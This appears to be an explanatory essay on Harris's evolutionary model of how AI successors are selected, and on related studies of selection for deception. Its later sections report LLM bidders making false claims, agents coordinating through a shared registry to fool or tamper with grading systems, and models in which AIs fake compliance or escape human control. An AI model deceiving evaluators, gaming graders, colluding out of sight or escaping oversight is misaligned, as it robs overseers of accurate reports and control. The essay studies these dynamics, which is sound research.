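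With mutation, a population can settle well below the best available fitness. For example, fitness might depend on two traits and have two peaks. One peak has a height of 4 but is only as wide as the distance a typical mutation moves offspring. The other has a height of 2 but is ten times as wide. By Harris's formula, a population on the narrow peak grows 1.53-fold per generation and one on the broad peak grows 1.81-fold, so the population on the lower peak comes to dominate, an effect biologists call "survival of the flattest".

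DNA mutations are mostly small and roughly reversible. AIs, however, may design successors that have little in common with them, choosing from an almost endless range of programs. The number of programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, though nearly all of them would crash or do nothing. Harris therefore replaces the list of genotypes with an infinite tree, in which each program branches into the successors it might propose and no path leads back to an earlier program.

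A program's own code determines which successors it proposes, but people decide what computing resources its successors get. These resources are the measure of the program's fitness in the model. People might base their decision on how well the program does some other job, or on their own judgement after talking to it.

### How a line of descent grows

Harris puts these two influences into two matrices, or tables of numbers. Each entry in Q is the probability that one program proposes another as its successor. F contains each program's fitness on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. If y(t) lists the amount of each program in generation t, the next generation is:

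y(t+1) = QF y(t)

Suppose 10 copies of a program with fitness 3 propose successor X 70% of the time and successor Y 30% of the time. F acts first, turning the 10 copies into 30 successors, and Q then divides these into 21 of X and 9 of Y.

A program with high fitness can still lose in the long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting from one copy of each, their lines grow as follows:

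| Generation | A's line | B's line | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 73% |
| 10 | 3 | 1,024 | 99.7% |

B's line overtakes A's in the second generation. Harris measures this kind of success by the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a line multiplies per generation over the very long run. It is the limit, as t grows, of the t-th root of the line's size after t generations. This root is always 2 for B, while for A it falls from 1.44 after three generations to 1.01 after a hundred and approaches 1. A line with a higher exponent eventually takes over from one with a lower exponent. Some lines have no exponent because their fitness swings in ever longer cycles, so Harris uses upper and lower limits for them. People who allocate computing by present fitness can't observe the exponent, because it depends on successors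 that nobody has designed yet.

A program's exponent is at least as high as that of any of its descendants, since their growth counts towards its own. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1, and every program is equally likely to propose a better or a worse successor. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8, and so on. A line that always takes the better step approaches a fitness of 2. A line whose first step is worse drops to 1/2 and can never get above 1, however good its later steps are. Every line that takes a worse step eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

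### When fitness rises

The basic rule doesn't force fitness to rise. If each program proposes only one possible successor, and fitness halves with each generation (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on), there are no alternatives to select from and fitness falls towards zero. Harris points out that an intelligent program might design worse successors because a temporary loss could be a necessary step towards later success.

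He then adds conditions that prevent such a decline. Under "η-preservation" (η is the Greek letter eta), every program has at least a fixed probability η of proposing a successor at least as fit as itself. Average fitness can still fluctuate, but its long-run geometric mean is at least η times the highest reachable fitness. For example, if η is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 20, the long-run geometric mean is at least 2.

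Under the stronger condition of "η-locking", every program produces a locked copy of itself with probability at least η. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges on the highest reachable value, and nearly all programs end up close to it. For example, once a design with a fitness of 2 exists, its locked copies double every generation, whatever the design's other successors do. If the locked copies start as one in a thousand programs and the rest of the population grows 1.5-fold per generation, they will make up half the population after about 24 generations. If a better design appears later, its locked copies will overtake them.

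This result has a drawback for anyone hoping for endless improvement, because locked copies design nothing new and eventually make up almost the whole population. The result also requires that a copy's fitness never change. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive can preserve good agents partly because their test scores stay fixed, but customers and developers change what they reward.

If fitness has no upper limit, locking isn't enough to keep failures rare. Suppose the offspring of each record-breaking design are 10% locked copies, 5% even better designs and 85% failures with zero fitness. If each new record is so high that the design's offspring vastly outnumber the rest of the population, failures can repeatedly make up nearly 85% of the population even as average fitness reaches ever higher values. Harris doesn't know whether the average can also keep returning to low levels when fitness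 is unlimited.

### Why high fitness doesn't rule out catastrophe

In Harris's model, an AI's fitness depends on what people reward, while its utility is its worth to them. Two programs with the same fitness can differ in utility, and the population's utility is the average over its programs. If η-locking holds, fitness is bounded, and the average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, then the population's expected utility converges to the average for the fittest programs. That average could still be low if people reward the wrong things.

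If utility has no lower limit, expected utility may not converge. Suppose that in a population of a million programs, 999,999 are worth 1 each and the last one does 10 million units of harm. The average utility is about −9. Selection might later reduce harmful programs to one in a billion, but if that one can do 100 billion units of harm, the average is about −99. Harris gives an extreme example in which utility equals the logarithm of fitness. A program with zero fitness then has a utility of minus infinity, so one such program outweighs all the others. The formula is only an illustration, since a dangerous program could also have high fitness. A limit on fitness restricts how much computing a program's successors receive, but a program can cause a catastrophe without having any successors.

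### Selection for deception

Harris also considers evaluators who reward both real capability and successful deception. Deception here covers anything that makes an AI seem better to its evaluators than it is, whether or not the AI intends it. Suppose one design scores 6 for capability and gains 3 more by deceiving its evaluators, while an honest design scores 8. The deceptive design spreads because its total fitness is 9, even though it is less capable. If it starts as 1% of the population and both designs copy themselves perfectly, it will make up half after about 39 generations.

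Under Harris's theorem, however, the design that scores 6 and 3 would not win in the end. He assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, so some line can combine a capability of 8 with a deception of 3 and score 11. With η-locking and bounded fitness, the population converges on the highest reachable level of both. But if capability and deception needed the same limited resources, so that no design could have both the 8 and the 3, the less capable deceiver could win permanently.

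This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that deception increases fitness. If evaluators catch and penalise deceptive AIs often enough, deception no longer increases fitness, just as misleading AIs stop spreading when developers withdraw enough of them. The reward for deception is an input to the model, which doesn't predict how well evaluators will detect deception.

There is some experimental evidence that deception can help AIs compete. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner from the bidders' statements alone. In a separate role as auditor, it compared those statements with the bidders' real abilities. When the bidders submitted a single proposal and nobody had mentioned deception, they made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions. The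 researchers then let agents review a session and rewrite their own instructions. In the setting that allowed deception, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max went from winning 12% of the time to 56%, and it made more false claims.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rival strategies can't displace. But each agent revised its instructions only once, and the strategies didn't compete over many generations. The experiment supports Harris's assumption that deception can earn rewards from a poorly informed judge, but it hardly tests his long-run prediction.

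### Would objective tests help?

Harris suggests allocating computing power to AIs by their performance on a well-defined computational task, without human judgement. He accepts that AIs might still exploit faults in the test, as programs have done in evolutionary search, but argues that selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving people. His argument is convincing for a task such as proving a theorem, where a proof checker can verify the answer.

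It is less convincing when the automatic grader is a language model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes hidden instructions that steer such graders towards the result an attacker wants. An AI that evolved to mislead these graders might also be good at misleading people.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a serious incident, apparently the one a reader had raised with Boudry. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave cybersecurity tasks to about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments. The agents turned a shared software registry into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Independent investigators found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system instead of solving the tasks.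 Some agents refused to take part or showed restraint. The incident shows that agents can treat a grading system as something to attack, but it doesn't show how they came to do so.

A test of task performance can also fail to measure good conduct. In a model by Brennan and colleagues, copies of an agent choose between completing a task and following a rule. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%, and copies that make the wrong choice leave no successors. A line that always chooses the task dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. The line that grows fastest has 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% the rule, even though each copy has only a 68% chance of being right. If the test rewards only the task, selection removes the copies that follow the rule. Harris's remedy could therefore eliminate selection for good conduct along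 with selection for deceiving people, unless the test also measures conduct.

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) simulated how quickly populations adjust when their environment changes. Natural selection took about 145 generations to recover 99% of the growth lost to outdated behaviour. Populations that also inherited what their parents had learned took 22, and those whose members also generated and tested variants of themselves took 6.2. But if the evaluator that chooses among variants has the wrong target, AIs approach that target just as fast, and testing more variants gets them there sooner instead of correcting the error. Selection by real results can eventually correct the population if some AIs already behave correctly. This correction is slowest when the evaluator is nearly right, because the correct AIs then have only a small advantage.

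Improving the test reduces deception in a simulation from Eicher (2026), *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a true value. Deceptive beliefs score well but do harm. When scores and values are unrelated, about 25% of beliefs are deceptive at the start, and selection raises this to about 35%. When scores and values match perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remain. Even with a correlation of 0.8, some deceptive beliefs can spread through the whole population.

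Eicher also compared several remedies. On its own, changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' true value. Better evaluators reduced deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores. Combining both with new variation among the models reduced deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points without lowering scores. The simulation represents better evaluators only by raising the correlation between score and value, so it does not show how to build them.

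### What the model leaves out

Harris acknowledges that his model is extremely simplified:

- AIs don't communicate, form coalitions or plan around one another.
- They can't change how they design successors in response to other AIs or to people.
- Each design has one parent, so AIs can't merge or reuse parts of several earlier systems.
- People always control the computing resources.

The first omission already matters, since the agents in the OpenAI incident worked together through their message board. The last matters most in the long run, because an AI that could buy or steal computing power would partly determine its own fitness.

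*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT, cites Harris's model and presents a later one that includes people's responses and the possible end of their control. In it, AIs that share weights or infrastructure sometimes all fail together, and people can restore them. Helping people takes resources that an AI could have used to copy itself, but if people prefer to restore helpful AIs, helping also insures an AI against these failures.

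Suppose that such failures occur in 5% of generations, helping people reduces an AI's growth by 10%, and people restore every helpful AI and no others. If AIs can't restore themselves, selection favours lines in which half of the AIs help people. If they can restore themselves half as well as people can, the favoured share falls to 2.5%, and if they can do so more than about 53% as well, it is zero. Even when selection favours some helpfulness, there may be too little for humans to survive as AIs become more numerous. But AIs that depend entirely on people for restoration can't drive the human population to zero in this model, because their own numbers collapse as people become less able to restore them.

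Lo and Zhao also consider what happens when people punish AIs that seem unhelpful by restricting their reproduction. In their example, real compliance costs an AI 10% of its growth, faking compliance costs 15%, and escaping human control costs 20%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of compliant AIs and 10% of openly self-directed ones, which spend everything on their own reproduction. The table shows how fast each type grows relative to a self-directed AI that nobody punishes:

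| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Faking compliance | Escaping control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Real compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty favours openly self-directed AIs. A stronger one favours AIs that fake compliance, because evaluators sometimes punish compliant AIs by mistake. More accurate evaluators would widen the range. If they misjudged fewer than about 5.6% of AIs, compliance would beat faking even under the harshest penalty.

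Compliance may not last once people lose control over which AIs reproduce. Suppose people then treat helpful and self-directed AIs alike, helping reduces growth by 5%, and AIs go through 50 generations in one human generation. Over those 50 generations, the ratio of always-helpful to self-directed AIs would fall to about 8% of its initial value. Lo and Zhao present such results as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because it is hard to estimate how often AIs will fail together or how accurately people can identify the helpful ones.
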